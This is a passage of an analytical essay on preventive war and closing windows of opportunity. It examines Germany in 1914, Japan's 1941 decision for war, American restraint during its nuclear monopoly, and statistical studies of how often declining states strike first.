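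Mobilisation timetables cannot explain the blank cheque, because the Kaiser gave it three weeks before any great power began to mobilise. Germany also saw Russia preparing but did not mobilise until Russia had called up its whole army, partly so that Russia would look like the aggressor. On 31 July Lerchenfeld found officials in Berlin sorry that Austria-Hungary had turned down mediation, because accepting it would have put Russia further in the wrong. Germany would probably not have given up a few days' head start to look better if it had thought those days decisive.

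The timetable did a great deal of harm in the last days before the war. On 31 July Germany gave Russia twelve hours to stop mobilising and France eighteen hours to declare whether it would stay neutral. On 1 August a misleading telegram from London suggested that France might stay out of the war. HistoryNet relates that the Kaiser told Moltke to send the whole army east. Moltke was appalled, because the trains were about to carry it west. Within days a dispute over Serbia became an attack on France and Belgium, largely because Germany had prepared no other way to fight.

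### Prevention, doctrine or miscalculation

The German historian Fritz Fischer reopened the debate in 1961 by arguing that Germany had gone to war deliberately to become a world power. In a passage reproduced by the blog wiser today (2007), Fischer concludes that Moltke, given his repeated statements, "must have wanted to fight this war before 1917". Fischer's case is strong on timing, because Moltke had called for war well before the crisis, gave the same reasons to several people and urged speed once the crisis came. But if Germany also wanted conquests, the closing window explains the timing of the war better than Germany's desire for it.

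In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that major wars usually begin when a dominant military power expects a deep and unavoidable decline. Keck (2014) uses Copeland's account to reject the idea that Europe stumbled into war in 1914. Copeland's account is valuable because it explains why the government with the strongest army on the continent was also the most afraid of the future. It fits Bethmann less well, since in early June he thought the best moment for war had passed nine years earlier.

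Scholars disagree about how much evidence is needed to call a war preventive. In *Was the first world war a preventive war?*, John Vasquez writes that some apply the label if anyone in the attacking government had a preventive motive, while others require that motive to have been the main cause. He takes the stricter view. Moltke's statements easily meet the looser standard. Meeting the stricter one would also require showing that Bethmann and the Kaiser acted for Moltke's reason, and that they would have refused the blank cheque if they had not expected Russia to grow stronger. Stevenson finds the evidence of a premeditated war inconclusive. He considers the arms race a necessary but not sufficient cause of the war, and important to its timing.

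Van Evera instead blames the "cult of the offensive", the belief that attackers had a great advantage. He quotes German officers who considered attack far superior to defence, and traces the Schlieffen plan to that belief. Jack Snyder similarly argued that general staffs favoured offensive plans because these suited their professional interests. On this reading, the window was mostly a misperception by the generals. Defenders with machine guns and artillery soon proved able to hold a line of trenches, so Germany might have withstood a larger Russian army in 1917. Belief in the offensive made Russia's growth look more dangerous, mobilisation more urgent and the coming war shorter than they were. But France and Russia had also switched to offensive plans by 1914, so doctrine alone does not explain why Berlin and Vienna forced the crisis.

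Other historians spread the responsibility more widely. In Mombauer's summary, Christopher Clark finds a smoking gun "in the hands of every major character". This view has some support. France and Russia agreed to oppose Austria-Hungary's demands, apparently without discussing which of them might be fair. Russia began military preparations very early. Britain's cabinet was divided, so Britain could not say whether it would fight, and Bethmann could keep hoping it would stay neutral. Jarausch thinks Bethmann took a calculated risk, willing to accept a continental war but hoping for a local one that would split his opponents. His gamble failed when Russia mobilised, the German army insisted on invading Belgium and Britain entered the war.

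Mombauer accepts that every government took risks but denies that they were equally responsible. She argues that Austria-Hungary and Germany created the crisis deliberately and that the others reacted to it. This seems right on the evidence of July, but it does not show that Berlin wanted the large war that followed. A government can knowingly risk a large war, partly because it expects a worse one later, while still hoping for a small one.

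### Does the bargaining model fit?

In Powell's model, a power shift makes war certain only if it is large compared with what the war will destroy. German leaders talked of good and bad prospects rather than percentages, so any figure is a guess. Suppose Moltke thought Germany had a 60 per cent chance of winning in 1914 and would have a 20 per cent chance by 1917. No peaceful deal would then have been possible if he expected war to destroy less than about 29 per cent of what was in dispute. A short war might have met that condition. On 31 July the General Staff expected to beat France in four weeks. Bethmann was less sure. In June he had told Lerchenfeld that a war between armies of millions would not end as quickly as the war of 1870, and he wondered how Germany would feed its people. The war killed about ten million people and destroyed the German, Austro-Hungarian and Russian empires.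 If Berlin had foreseen those losses, even a 40-point shift would probably not have been enough to make war certain.

The model also assumes that the two sides agree about the odds, which they did not in 1914. Stevenson describes French staff papers from 1911–12 that were increasingly confident of victory, and Russian service ministers who were enthusiastic about fighting in July 1914. The German generals were confident too. Suppose each side gives itself a 60 per cent chance of winning and expects war to destroy a tenth of the prize. Each will demand at least 54 per cent of it, so no division can satisfy both, even if neither expects its strength to change. Optimism on both sides could therefore have caused the war without any closing window, though it would not explain why Moltke was in a hurry.

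Russia's behaviour also fits the model poorly. Under the model, a rising state should make concessions while it is weak and use its greater strength to gain more later. Russia made such a concession in 1909, when it accepted Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia because its army could not risk a war. By 1914 the country had even more to gain from waiting. 1914-1918-Online's *Russian Empire* stresses that the Great Programme would not produce results for years and that Russia's leaders did not want to start a war. They advised Serbia not to resist an invasion and supported British mediation. But they would not abandon Serbia, partly because they feared that Russia would lose its standing as a great power if it backed down again. They might therefore have seen giving way in 1914 as a permanent loss rather than a way to secure three more years of peace.

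A deal may have been possible. Russia could hardly have made a credible promise to use its future strength with restraint, but nobody found out what it would have offered, because Austria-Hungary designed its ultimatum to Serbia to be rejected and Germany did not make its ally negotiate.

Germany had passed up better chances for war before 1914, which is the fact hardest to reconcile with the strong claim. It did not attack in 1905, when Russia was nearly helpless, or in 1909, which Moltke and his Austrian counterpart later called a missed opportunity, or after Moltke asked for war in 1912. The deadline was closer by 1914, but other things had also changed. German leaders liked the idea of a crisis in the Balkans because Austria-Hungary would be certain to fight, which it had not been during the earlier disputes over Morocco.

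## Japan in 1941

In 1941 Japan had a fast-growing rival, the United States, and was losing the means to fight at all, because its ships and aircraft ran on imported oil that it could no longer buy. Germany in 1914 had also feared a rival that was growing stronger, but its own army would have been no weaker in 1917. Japan had been at war in China since 1937 and had allied itself with Germany and Italy in 1940. On 7 December 1941 it attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor and began to conquer South-East Asia.

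### The oil embargo

The United States had restricted exports of aviation fuel and scrap iron to Japan since 1940 but kept selling it other oil. In July 1941 Japan moved to occupy southern French Indochina, within reach of British Malaya and the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. The United States and Britain froze Japanese assets on 26 July, and the Dutch colonial government did the same a day later.

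The full American embargo had no clear starting date, although *Period of Tension Prior to the Pacific War*, a postwar account of Japanese policy, dates it to 17 August. Record explains in *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (2009) that President Roosevelt wanted only a limited embargo because he thought a complete one would drive Japan to attack the Dutch East Indies. Officials who wanted a tougher policy, including Dean Acheson at the State Department, then refused every Japanese application for an export licence or for the release of frozen funds. When Roosevelt discovered in August that oil exports had stopped, he did not reverse the decision. Japan had lost about 80 per cent of its oil supply. Its leaders had thought the chance of such a cutoff was at most 50 per cent.

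Japan had about 8.4 million tons of oil in storage and needed at least 4 million tons a year, so its stocks could last roughly two years without fighting. But in September, Teiichi Suzuki, who ran the government's Planning Board, warned in his *Explanation by President of the Planning Board Suzuki at the Imperial Conference* (1941) that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July. He may have left out fuel already issued to the army and navy, as his board had done in a July report.

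War would use up the oil faster, so attacking made sense only if Japan could capture more. *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy* reproduces a forecast that Suzuki presented on 30 October for a war beginning in December. The table gives his figures in millions of tons, along with the consumption they imply.

| Year of war | Oil produced | Oil used | Stock at end of year |
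|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.85 | 6.70 | 2.55 |
| Second | 2.60 | 5.00 | 0.15 |
| Third | 5.30 | 4.75 | 0.70 |

At the end of the second year, Japan would have about eleven days' supply of fuel left. If it waited until March 1942 to attack, demand would exceed supply by the middle of the second year and it would have to stop fighting. Even under the government's hopeful assumptions about captured oilfields and shipping, a three-month delay could make the war impossible.

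### The naval balance

The American navy was also growing. In July 1940 Congress had approved a 70 per cent increase in the navy's tonnage, including 18 aircraft carriers. At the end of 1941 the United States had more than 1.9 million tons of warships planned or under construction, while Japan had less than 320,000. The table lists the tonnage ratios that Record reports alongside the aircraft forecasts from *Estimate of the Situation Prior to Outbreak of War*, a postwar account of Japanese naval planning.

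| Year | Japanese naval tonnage as a share of American | Aircraft built for Japan's navy | Aircraft built in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 70% | | |
| 1942 | 65% | 4,000 | 47,900 |
| 1943 | 50% | 8,000 | 85,000 |
| 1944 | 30% | 12,000 | over 100,000 |

The American aircraft figures include the army's planes. Japan expected its army to receive about as many planes as its navy, but could hardly use army planes in a war at sea.

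Japan's navy had only 70 per cent of the American navy's tonnage, but the United States also had to keep ships in the Atlantic. In November Admiral Osami Nagano, the chief of the Naval General Staff, put the overall ratio of usable ships at 7.5 to 10 and said that 60 per cent of the American strength was in the Pacific. On those figures Japan was ahead there by 7.5 to 6. If the Americans kept dividing their fleet in the same way, Japan would fall behind in the Pacific once its overall ratio dropped below 60 per cent. According to the forecast, that would happen between 1942 and 1943.

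Japan's window of opportunity in 1941 was real, although Van Evera argues that leaders often imagine windows that do not exist. In 1944 the United States built 37,500 combat aircraft and Japan built 8,300.

### The autumn conferences

Japan's ministers and military chiefs settled policy at liaison conferences, then presented it for approval at an imperial conference, where the Emperor usually sat in silence. In June 1941, before the embargo, the high command concluded that "a war plan cannot be formed" for fighting Britain and the United States at once, as Aizawa recounts in *Japanese Strategy in the First Phase of the Pacific War*. On 6 September an imperial conference agreed to complete preparations for that war by early October, and to decide on war if negotiations then looked hopeless.

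Nagano argued for haste in his *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano at the Imperial Conference* (1941), saying that Japan's oil supply was shrinking daily and that American forces would be hard to oppose by the second half of 1942. He also admitted that Japan had no means of invading the United States or breaking its will to fight. Even if Japan won a great naval battle, he thought the Americans would probably turn to a long war in which their industry would matter more. He wanted Japan to seize the oilfields and strategic bases quickly, then hold on.

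On 24 September Nagano and the army's chief of staff, Hajime Sugiyama, told the government to choose between war and diplomacy by 15 October. They wanted to finish most of the southern campaign by mid-March, in case the Soviet Union attacked from the north. Prime Minister Fumimaro Konoe met four of his ministers on 12 October and argued for continuing the talks. Hideki Tojo, the war minister, saw no chance of success unless Japan gave way on keeping troops in China, and he opposed giving way. Konoe resigned four days later and Tojo replaced him. The Emperor told the new government to reconsider the question without feeling bound by the September decision.

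The Liaison Conference judged in *Conclusions Reached After Study* (1941) that March 1942 would be a better date diplomatically, partly because the war in Europe would have further weakened Britain and the Soviet Union by then. But the military concluded that waiting until March would make an offensive "absolutely impossible". The garrisons of Malaya and the Philippines were growing by about 4,000 men a month, and eleven new air bases there would be ready early in 1942.

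Ministers and commanders debated three options on 1 and 2 November. Japan could refrain from war even if the talks failed, attack immediately, or negotiate while preparing to attack in December. Supporters of restraint said it was foolhardy to start a second war before ending the one in China, and proposed making synthetic oil. Their opponents replied that reaching an output of 4 million tons a year would take four to seven years, whereas the navy and air force would have to stop operating within two. Those who wanted war at once added that the weather would rule out landings for a year after December. This account comes from *Testimony by War Minister Tojo before the International Military Tribunal*, and Tojo had reason to make the decision look unavoidable. At two in the morning, the conference chose to negotiate while preparing to attack. Foreign Minister Shigenori Togo and Finance Minister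 Okinori Kaya held out for a few hours before agreeing.

On 1 November Navy Minister Shigetaro Shimada gave the navy "a very good chance of victory" in the opening campaign and against an approaching American fleet, but had little confidence if the war went into a third year. Three days later Nagano said it was hard to tell whether Japan could win a war lasting several years. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who commanded the fleet, had told Konoe in 1940 that he could run wild for six months or a year but had no confidence beyond that. Nobody seems to have expressed Japan's chances as a percentage.

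### What a settlement would have required

In August Konoe had offered to meet Roosevelt in person. The Americans wanted agreement on the main issues first, partly because they expected some groups in Japan to obstruct any deal. On 20 November Japan proposed a temporary arrangement, known as Plan B. Japan would advance no further in South-East Asia and could move its troops from southern to northern Indochina. In return the United States would sell it oil, restore trade and stop obstructing its efforts to settle the war in China. Secretary of State Cordell Hull refused, because accepting would have implied ending American aid to the Chinese government.

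Hull's reply of 26 November called for Japan to withdraw its forces from China and Indochina. Japan would have to give up much more if "China" included Manchuria, which it had controlled since the early 1930s. When the president of the Emperor's advisory council asked about this at the conference on 1 December, Togo said that he was not sure but believed Manchuria was included, and the conference approved the war that afternoon without finding out.

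This was a commitment problem of the kind Fearon and Powell describe. A paper prepared for the September conference argued that if Japan gave way, a stronger United States "is sure to demand more and more concessions on our part". Renewed oil sales would have eased the fuel shortage, but Washington could have stopped them again after completing its new fleet. A large delivery in advance would have reduced that risk for Japan, but it would also have given Japan American fuel for the war in China and perhaps for a later attack on the United States.

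Japan also tried to limit the shift in power, as Chadefaux's theory suggests a declining state should. One of its minimum demands in September was that the United States and Britain stop strengthening their bases in the Far East. But this would not have stopped American shipbuilding, which was the larger threat to Japan's position.

### A poor chance now or none later

The two causes of Japan's decline, the American naval programme and the oil embargo, had different effects on its decision. In June 1941, eleven months after Congress approved the naval programme, Japan's leaders still considered war with the United States unworkable. Three months later they were preparing for it, although the odds had not improved. The embargo is the most likely reason. They also planned to call off the attack if negotiations succeeded by the end of November. Together, these facts are good evidence that the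 loss of oil determined the timing of the war. However, Japan had brought on the embargo by expanding south, and it wanted more than oil in return for peace.

In principle, Powell's model covers a state with a poor chance of winning now and none later, because only the size of the fall matters. But the fall cannot be larger than the chance the state starts with. If Japan had a 20 per cent chance of winning in 1941 and none afterward, the fall was only 20 points, and a peaceful deal was possible if war would destroy at least about 17 per cent of what was in dispute. With a 10 per cent chance, the threshold is about 9 per cent. Japan expected a long war, which would probably destroy more than that, so on these terms the model does not imply that its attack was inevitable.

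Fearon's version, in which the rising state takes as much as it can, fits Japan's fears better. In that version, a state with no chance of winning later would get nothing from peace after the first year. With the discount factor of 0.95 used earlier, it would attack even with a 10 per cent chance of victory, provided that war destroyed less than half the stakes. Scott Sagan, whom Record cites, argues on similar grounds that Japan's decision was rational, a choice between "two repugnant alternatives" made after long debate.

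Whether war made sense for Japan depends largely on how bad giving in would have been. If Japan's leaders valued keeping the empire at 100, surviving as an independent country without it at 50 and total defeat at zero, war would make sense only with a better than even chance of keeping the empire. If they valued independence without the empire at only 5, one chance in ten would be enough. Nagano said in September that Japan faced national ruin whether it fought or submitted, which puts the value of giving in close to zero. Record thinks no great power would have accepted the American terms, and he attributes the war to pride as well as economic fear. But Washington was asking Japan to give up conquests, and Roosevelt and his military chiefs did not want a war in the Pacific because they thought Germany was the greater danger. Japan's leaders had good reason to expect worse terms later, but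 much less reason to think those terms would be as bad as defeat.

Japanese leaders also misjudged how the war might end. Since they could not force the United States to surrender, they hoped that early Japanese victories or the fall of Britain would turn American opinion against the war. Some officers thought Americans were too divided and comfortable to endure a long war. Instead, the attack on Pearl Harbor destroyed domestic opposition to Roosevelt's foreign policy. Japan might have captured the Dutch oilfields without attacking American territory, but the October study had ruled this out on the assumption that the United States would fight anyway. According to Record, Japanese leaders did not realize how hard it would have been for Roosevelt to persuade Congress to go to war over European colonies.

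Acheson saw little danger in cutting off Japan's oil because he believed that no rational Japanese leader could expect anything but disaster from attacking the United States. The attack did lead to disaster for Japan, but he gave too little weight to how bad the alternative to war looked to Japan's leaders.

Record finds that the liaison conferences never openly discussed what defeat would mean. The army's leaders regarded war with the United States as the navy's responsibility and saw no need to worry unless the navy declared victory impossible, which it did not do. At the meeting of 12 October, when such a statement might still have helped Konoe stop the war, Navy Minister Koshiro Oikawa left the choice to Konoe.

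## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1954, and how often states strike

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until August 1949, and for years afterwards it had many more than the Soviet Union. American officials expected to lose this advantage, and some wanted to attack before that happened. Neither President Truman nor President Eisenhower attacked. Writers on closing windows usually pick cases that ended in war, such as Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941. The American case is a useful check on their conclusions because the government had a large window and did not use it.

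### How large the advantage was

The United States had very few bombs when its monopoly began. The table combines official American figures from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* with estimates of the Soviet arsenal from *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a list published by the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP.

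| Year | American weapons | Their total power (megatons) | Soviet weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 5 |
| 1951 | 438 | 35.25 | 25 |
| 1952 | 841 | 49.95 | 50 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 72.80 | 120 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 339.01 | 150 |

Some reference works give higher American totals. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* lists 110 for 1948 and 369 for 1950. Both series start with a few bombs and grow very quickly after 1947.

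The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, ending the monopoly far sooner than Washington had thought possible, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*. The American lead in numbers still grew, from 169 weapons in 1949 to more than 1,500 in 1954. But the United States was about to lose the ability to attack without suffering a serious nuclear attack in return. Even 150 bombs could do terrible damage to American cities if Soviet aircraft could deliver them.

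### Who wanted to attack

In 1947 the political theorist James Burnham published *The Struggle for the World*, which VPM (2006) counts among the key works of the preventive-war school. Preventive war had its strongest support in the air force. No defence could stop every bomber, so many airmen concluded that the surest way to protect American cities was to destroy Soviet bombers and factories first (Gentile 2000, *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*).

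General Orvil Anderson took this reasoning furthest. In an official study of the air war against Japan, he wrote that an enemy commits an act of war when it builds a force intended to destroy the United States. By that definition, attacking first was self-defence. He repeated the argument in lectures as head of the Air War College, and in 1950 he recommended preventive war to an interviewer. The air force's chief of staff, Hoyt Vandenberg, removed him from his post. Shortly before, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews had said in a speech in Boston that Americans should pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace", but the government disowned the speech.

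The proposal also reached Truman through official channels. In December 1947 a board that had evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini, headed by the president of MIT, reported that offensive measures would be the only generally effective defence. It wanted the United States to be ready to use them before an enemy could do significant damage. A covering letter from Defense Secretary James Forrestal explained that these passages called for a law that would redefine aggression and oblige the president, after consulting the cabinet, to order an atomic attack to prevent one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the report to the White House with the passages in brackets and told Truman that such a change was a political decision for him to make. Truman, who later wrote in his memoirs that "you don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace," did not make the change.

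Gentile describes all of this as support for preventive war, but the Bikini board's proposal was closer to preemption, because the law it wanted dealt with an attack that was already beginning. Anderson's definition would have justified bombing the Soviet Union at any time after it started to build bombers. The strategist Bernard Brodie later wrote that preventive war had been a "live issue" before 1950 for "a very small but earnest minority" of Americans. That minority included a cabinet secretary and the head of the air force's senior college.

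### NSC 68 and the "wasting asset"

Dean Acheson, who had helped cut off Japan's oil in 1941, was secretary of state by the time of the Soviet test. He asked Paul Nitze, a senior official in his department, to rethink American strategy. Nitze and his team worked from February to April 1950, and Nitze considered war much more likely than it had been the autumn before, according to *America's Cold Warrior*. They produced the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a secret paper that became a foundation of American Cold War policy.

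Much of NSC 68 could have supported a case for preventive war. It warned that the West's relative military strength was declining and estimated that by 1954 a surprise Soviet attack could seriously damage vital centres of the United States. It expected surprise to be a very great advantage in the first phase of an atomic war. It also warned that if the Soviet Union came to believe a surprise attack could cancel American superiority, the existence of two large arsenals might act "not as a deterrent, but as an incitement to war". In Fearon and Powell's terms, NSC 68 described a power shift that was under way and would end in a large first-strike advantage.

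NSC 68 nevertheless rejected preventive war. Nitze's team doubted that an atomic attack would make the Soviet government surrender, and expected that Soviet forces could still occupy most or all of Eurasia. They thought the long war that followed would destroy free institutions in Western Europe, and that even victory would bring the United States little closer to winning the ideological conflict. They also thought many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, and that responsibility for it would be "morally corrosive". NSC 68 did accept preemption. If a Soviet attack was on its way, American forces should strike with their full weight, if possible before it arrived.

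The paper proposed rearming quickly instead, since the West had far greater economic and military potential than the Soviet bloc but had not turned it into forces. The Korean War began two months later and persuaded Congress to pay for much of the programme.

In his article *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89), the historian Marc Trachtenberg argued that the fear of losing nuclear superiority strongly influenced American policy, although it never led to a deliberate attack. The title is a financial term for something that loses value over time, such as a lease or a mine. In 1950 and 1951 American leaders thought they were too weak for a general war, so they were careful not to widen the fighting in Korea. By 1953 rearmament had made the United States much stronger and more willing to threaten escalation. But its leaders expected this second advantage to fade once the Soviet Union had a large stock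 of hydrogen bombs.

Trachtenberg returned to preventive war in a later book. *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1* (Jervis, Betts and colleagues, 2012) discusses it. He admits that his research convinced him he had been wrong about how common the motive was. Richard Betts praises the admission but finds him a little too sympathetic to preventive war, and thinks he makes too little of the difference between prevention and preemption. Robert Jervis raises the more general concern that leaders often improvise and follow contradictory policies, so a historian who fits their actions into a coherent picture may find more consistency than there was. This concern matters here because much of the evidence for the preventive motive consists of proposals and remarks that nobody acted on. It is less damaging to the claim that American leaders took more risks when they felt stronger, since that claim is about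 what they did.

### Eisenhower's reviews

When Eisenhower took office in January 1953, a shortage of bombs was no longer an obstacle to a preventive attack. The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in August, and in September Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that an endless arms race might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. If so, Americans would have to ask whether they had a duty to future generations to "initiate war at the most propitious moment that we could designate". His reasoning resembles both the argument about closing windows of opportunity and Powell's point that a state may attack to escape the permanent cost of deterring a rival.

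Eisenhower raised the question of preventive war, but his formal decisions went against it. In the summer of 1953, three teams of officials worked out rival strategies for him, one of which aimed to push back Soviet power. The policy he approved in October, NSC 162/2, gave up that aim. In the spring of 1954, a study group working for the Joint Chiefs proposed that the government consider deliberately bringing on a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a serious threat. The army's chief of staff, Matthew Ridgway, objected that this went against the country's founding principles. In August, Eisenhower told reporters that he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed a preventive war. By the end of the year, the government had explicitly rejected the idea in its statement of basic security policy.

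### Why the United States held back

The shortage of bombs is a good explanation for the early years. At the end of 1948 the United States owned only 50. In 1949 the Harmon Report, written by a committee of officers, concluded that a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry without breaking the population's will, and might even unite people behind their government. But a shortage can't explain 1953 and 1954, when the country had more than a thousand bombs.

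The Soviet army was an obstacle for longer. In 1950 the Joint Chiefs believed that it could overrun Western Europe, except possibly Scandinavia and the Iberian Peninsula, according to a passage of NSC 68 reproduced in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nitze's "Bludgeon"*. American planners expected to bomb the Soviet Union from bases such as Britain and then fight their way back onto the continent, much as they had between 1942 and 1945, so a war to protect Western Europe would have begun with its loss. In Powell's model, such losses mean that a larger shift in power is needed to make war certain. The danger to Western Europe eased as the Western allies rearmed, but it did not disappear.

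*Historical Trends on Preemption* ranks moral aversion to starting a war as probably the most important reason for American restraint. This is plausible, but moral aversion is difficult to separate from the other reasons, because no president ever had a plan for preventive war that promised a quick and easy victory. Nitze's team listed the military objections first, yet wrote that the moral and political ones were enough to "rule out an attack" unless a Soviet attack was coming. The aversion was to starting a war, and the same government was prepared to use atomic bombs on Soviet cities once one had begun. The paper also says that advocates of preventive war "never got a serious hearing", which is hard to reconcile with Eisenhower's letter to Dulles and the report that the Joint Chiefs sent to Truman.

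Doubt about what victory would achieve became more important as the arsenal grew. In June 1954 Eisenhower asked a group of senior officers to imagine that they had won and faced a ruined territory from the Elbe to Vladivostok, with no government or communications. He asked them what the civilised world would do about it. More bombs would only make this problem worse. The problem probably mattered more to Eisenhower than the military difficulties that had stopped Truman.

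Unlike Germany in 1914 or Japan in 1941, the United States could out-produce its rival, and it roughly tripled its military spending during the Korean War. Rearmament could not restore the nuclear monopoly, but it let Americans expect to stay strong enough to deter an attack. That expectation seems at least as important as moral aversion to striking first, because it made waiting much less frightening.

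The United States, the declining state, did not attack even though the Soviet Union, the rising one, made no concessions in return for the time it needed. The United Nations had debated a plan to put nuclear materials and factories under international ownership, with free inspection everywhere, but the two sides never agreed. The National Security Council paper observed that under such a plan the United States would have given up far more bombs, while the Soviet Union would have had to open a closed society to inspectors. It also noted that delay made an agreement less valuable, because the Soviet Union could more easily hide part of its stockpile as it grew.

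That counts against the claim that a government which sees its advantage ending will usually strike first. But the expected loss of superiority did lead to proposals for war and helped to justify an enormous military programme, which is consistent with the weaker claim that such a government will feel pressure to act.

### Do states jump through windows?

The title of Richard Ned Lebow's *Windows of opportunity* (1984) raises the question of whether states attack when they have such a chance. Some American strategists, including Nitze, had warned that the Soviet Union would soon have a window of its own, because its accurate missiles would be able to destroy most American land-based missiles in a surprise attack. They expected the early 1980s to be especially dangerous, but no such attack came.

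Lebow compared historical cases in which a state had a temporary military advantage and judged whether its leaders had acted on it. He concluded that they seldom do, because governments usually need a political reason for war and a favourable balance does not give them one. His method let him include windows that closed peacefully, but he studied a small number of cases and had no statistical sample, so his conclusion is a historian's judgement and cannot give a rate at which windows lead to war. The cases are also hard to count. Germany, for example, let better chances pass in 1905 and 1909, then took a worse one in 1914. This episode supports Lebow if it is counted as three windows, but supports his opponents if it is counted as one long decline.

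In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), Dan Reiter looked only for preemptive wars among the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980. He counted a war as preemptive if it broke out mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked very soon. Only three, less than 5 per cent, qualified: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and the Middle East war of 1967. The First World War is open to dispute, because fear of an imminent attack explains Germany's decisions of late July 1914 much better than it explains the "blank cheque", Germany's promise earlier that month to support Austria-Hungary.

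The 1967 war is the standard example. In mid-May the Soviet Union told Egypt, wrongly, that Israel was massing troops near the Syrian border. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, moved his army into Sinai and ordered out the United Nations peacekeepers there. On 22 May he closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, cutting Israel's route to the Red Sea. Israel had long said it would treat closing the straits as an act of war. It called up its reserves but could not keep so many people away from their jobs for long. On 30 May Jordan signed a defence pact with Egypt.

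The Israeli prime minister, Levi Eshkol, waited while the United States tried to organise an international fleet to reopen the straits, but few countries were willing to join. On 4 June the Israeli cabinet voted for war, and the next morning Israeli aircraft attacked Egypt's airfields. Within hours they had destroyed about 300 Egyptian planes, most of them on the ground, and they then crippled the air forces of Jordan and Syria. In six days Israel captured Sinai, the Gaza Strip, the West Bank and the Golan Heights.

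Few first strikes have brought as large a military advantage as Israel's in 1967. It is less certain that Israel had the fear that Reiter's definition requires. Egypt had prepared an attack for late May, but Nasser cancelled it. American intelligence did not think Egypt was about to strike in early June, and expected Israel to win quickly whoever attacked first. Menachem Begin, who was in the Israeli cabinet in 1967, said in 1982 that Egypt's deployments in Sinai did not prove that Nasser was really about to attack. Israel also had other reasons to fight, including the closed straits and the cost of keeping its army mobilised.

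Reiter argues that the number is small because striking first does political harm, which leaders often weigh more heavily than the military gain. Israel, for example, did not strike first in its next war, although it had seen what a first strike could achieve. On the morning of 6 October 1973, the government knew that Egypt and Syria would attack that day. The chief of staff asked for permission to bomb first, but Prime Minister Golda Meir refused because she feared that Israel would lose American help if it appeared to be the aggressor.

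Counts that include preventive wars are much higher. *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* covers 79 major wars between states since the Napoleonic Wars and classifies 19 to 33 per cent of them as preemptive or preventive, with a best estimate of 29 per cent, or about 23 wars. The share was 15 to 18 per cent between 1815 and 1900, and 30 to 39 per cent after 1945. If Reiter is right that preemptive wars are so rare, nearly all of the 23 must be preventive. The estimates vary widely because coding rules differ, and scholars of 1914 also disagree about what counts as preventive.

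### Measuring expected change

In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson built a statistical model to forecast each state's future power, so they did not have to judge each government's motives. They did this because earlier statistical studies had mostly used observed power rather than expected change. They used the forecasts to calculate how much a state's chance of winning a war against a particular rival would change. For each pair of states in their sample, the outcome was whether one started a war against the other.

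They found that when a state's expected chance of winning rises, its rival becomes more likely to attack it. This is the best statistical support for the weak claim, because the comparison includes pairs of states that stayed at peace. It does not support the strong claim, because war between any one pair is so rare in a given year that an expected power shift could double the risk and still leave peace by far the most likely result.

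The forecast is also only a substitute for what leaders believed. A model can project an economy or an army from past trends, but the Soviet test of 1949 came years before most American officials expected it. Governments can miss a coming shift or, as Van Evera argues, fear one that isn't coming. Both errors would usually make the link between expected shifts and war look weaker than it is, but it could look stronger than it is if governments that already want war exaggerate how fast a rival is growing.

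### Windows that closed quietly

Leaving out the windows that passed peacefully can reverse the conclusion drawn from a list of wars. Two hypothetical worlds each have 1,000 periods of rivalry and 40 wars, 10 of which began in a closing window.

| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Periods with a closing window | 100 | 400 |
| Wars that began in them | 10 (10%) | 10 (2.5%) |
| Other periods | 900 | 600 |
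| Wars that began in them | 30 (3.3%) | 30 (5%) |

In both worlds, a historian who studied only the wars would find that a quarter of them began in a closing window, even though a closing window triples the risk of war in the first world and halves it in the second. An estimate that 29 per cent of wars were preemptive or preventive has the same weakness, because it too is based only on wars.

Windows that passed without an attack are hard to find, because a government that decides against attacking has little reason to announce that it considered it. The Joint Chiefs' bracketed passages and Eisenhower's letter to Dulles were secret when they were written, and Trachtenberg was surprised by how much of this thinking he found in the archives. Other countries have opened far fewer of their files. Historians therefore probably know of most of the windows that ended in war but only some of those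 that did not, which makes windows look more dangerous than they are.

Bargaining distorts the evidence in the opposite direction. A rising state that sees its growth alarming a rival may offer the rival territory or trade. If power then shifts without a war, the case appears to show that such shifts are harmless, even though the danger of war prompted the offer. If the rising state limits its own forces instead, as Choiseul did with the French navy, the shift doesn't appear in the data at all. Both governments have the most reason to prevent the shifts most likely to cause a war, or to offset them with concessions, so the shifts left in the data may be the milder ones.

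A correlation like the one Bell and Johnson found has more than one possible explanation. A state that expects to be attacked will usually arm itself, so its chance of winning a future war rises shortly before the attack. The attack may then look like a response to the state's growing strength, even if the quarrel behind it began before the buildup. Controlling for past disputes can reduce this problem, but it cannot capture everything that made one government expect an attack and the other want to launch it.

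## Attacks on nuclear programmes, from Iraq in 1981 to Iran

Governments can estimate when a rival's nuclear weapons programme will produce its first bomb, and can attack before then, whereas economies and armies usually grow too gradually for anyone to name the year in which a rival will become dangerous. Israel and the United States have made such attacks several times since 1981, most recently in Iran.

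### A power shift with a date

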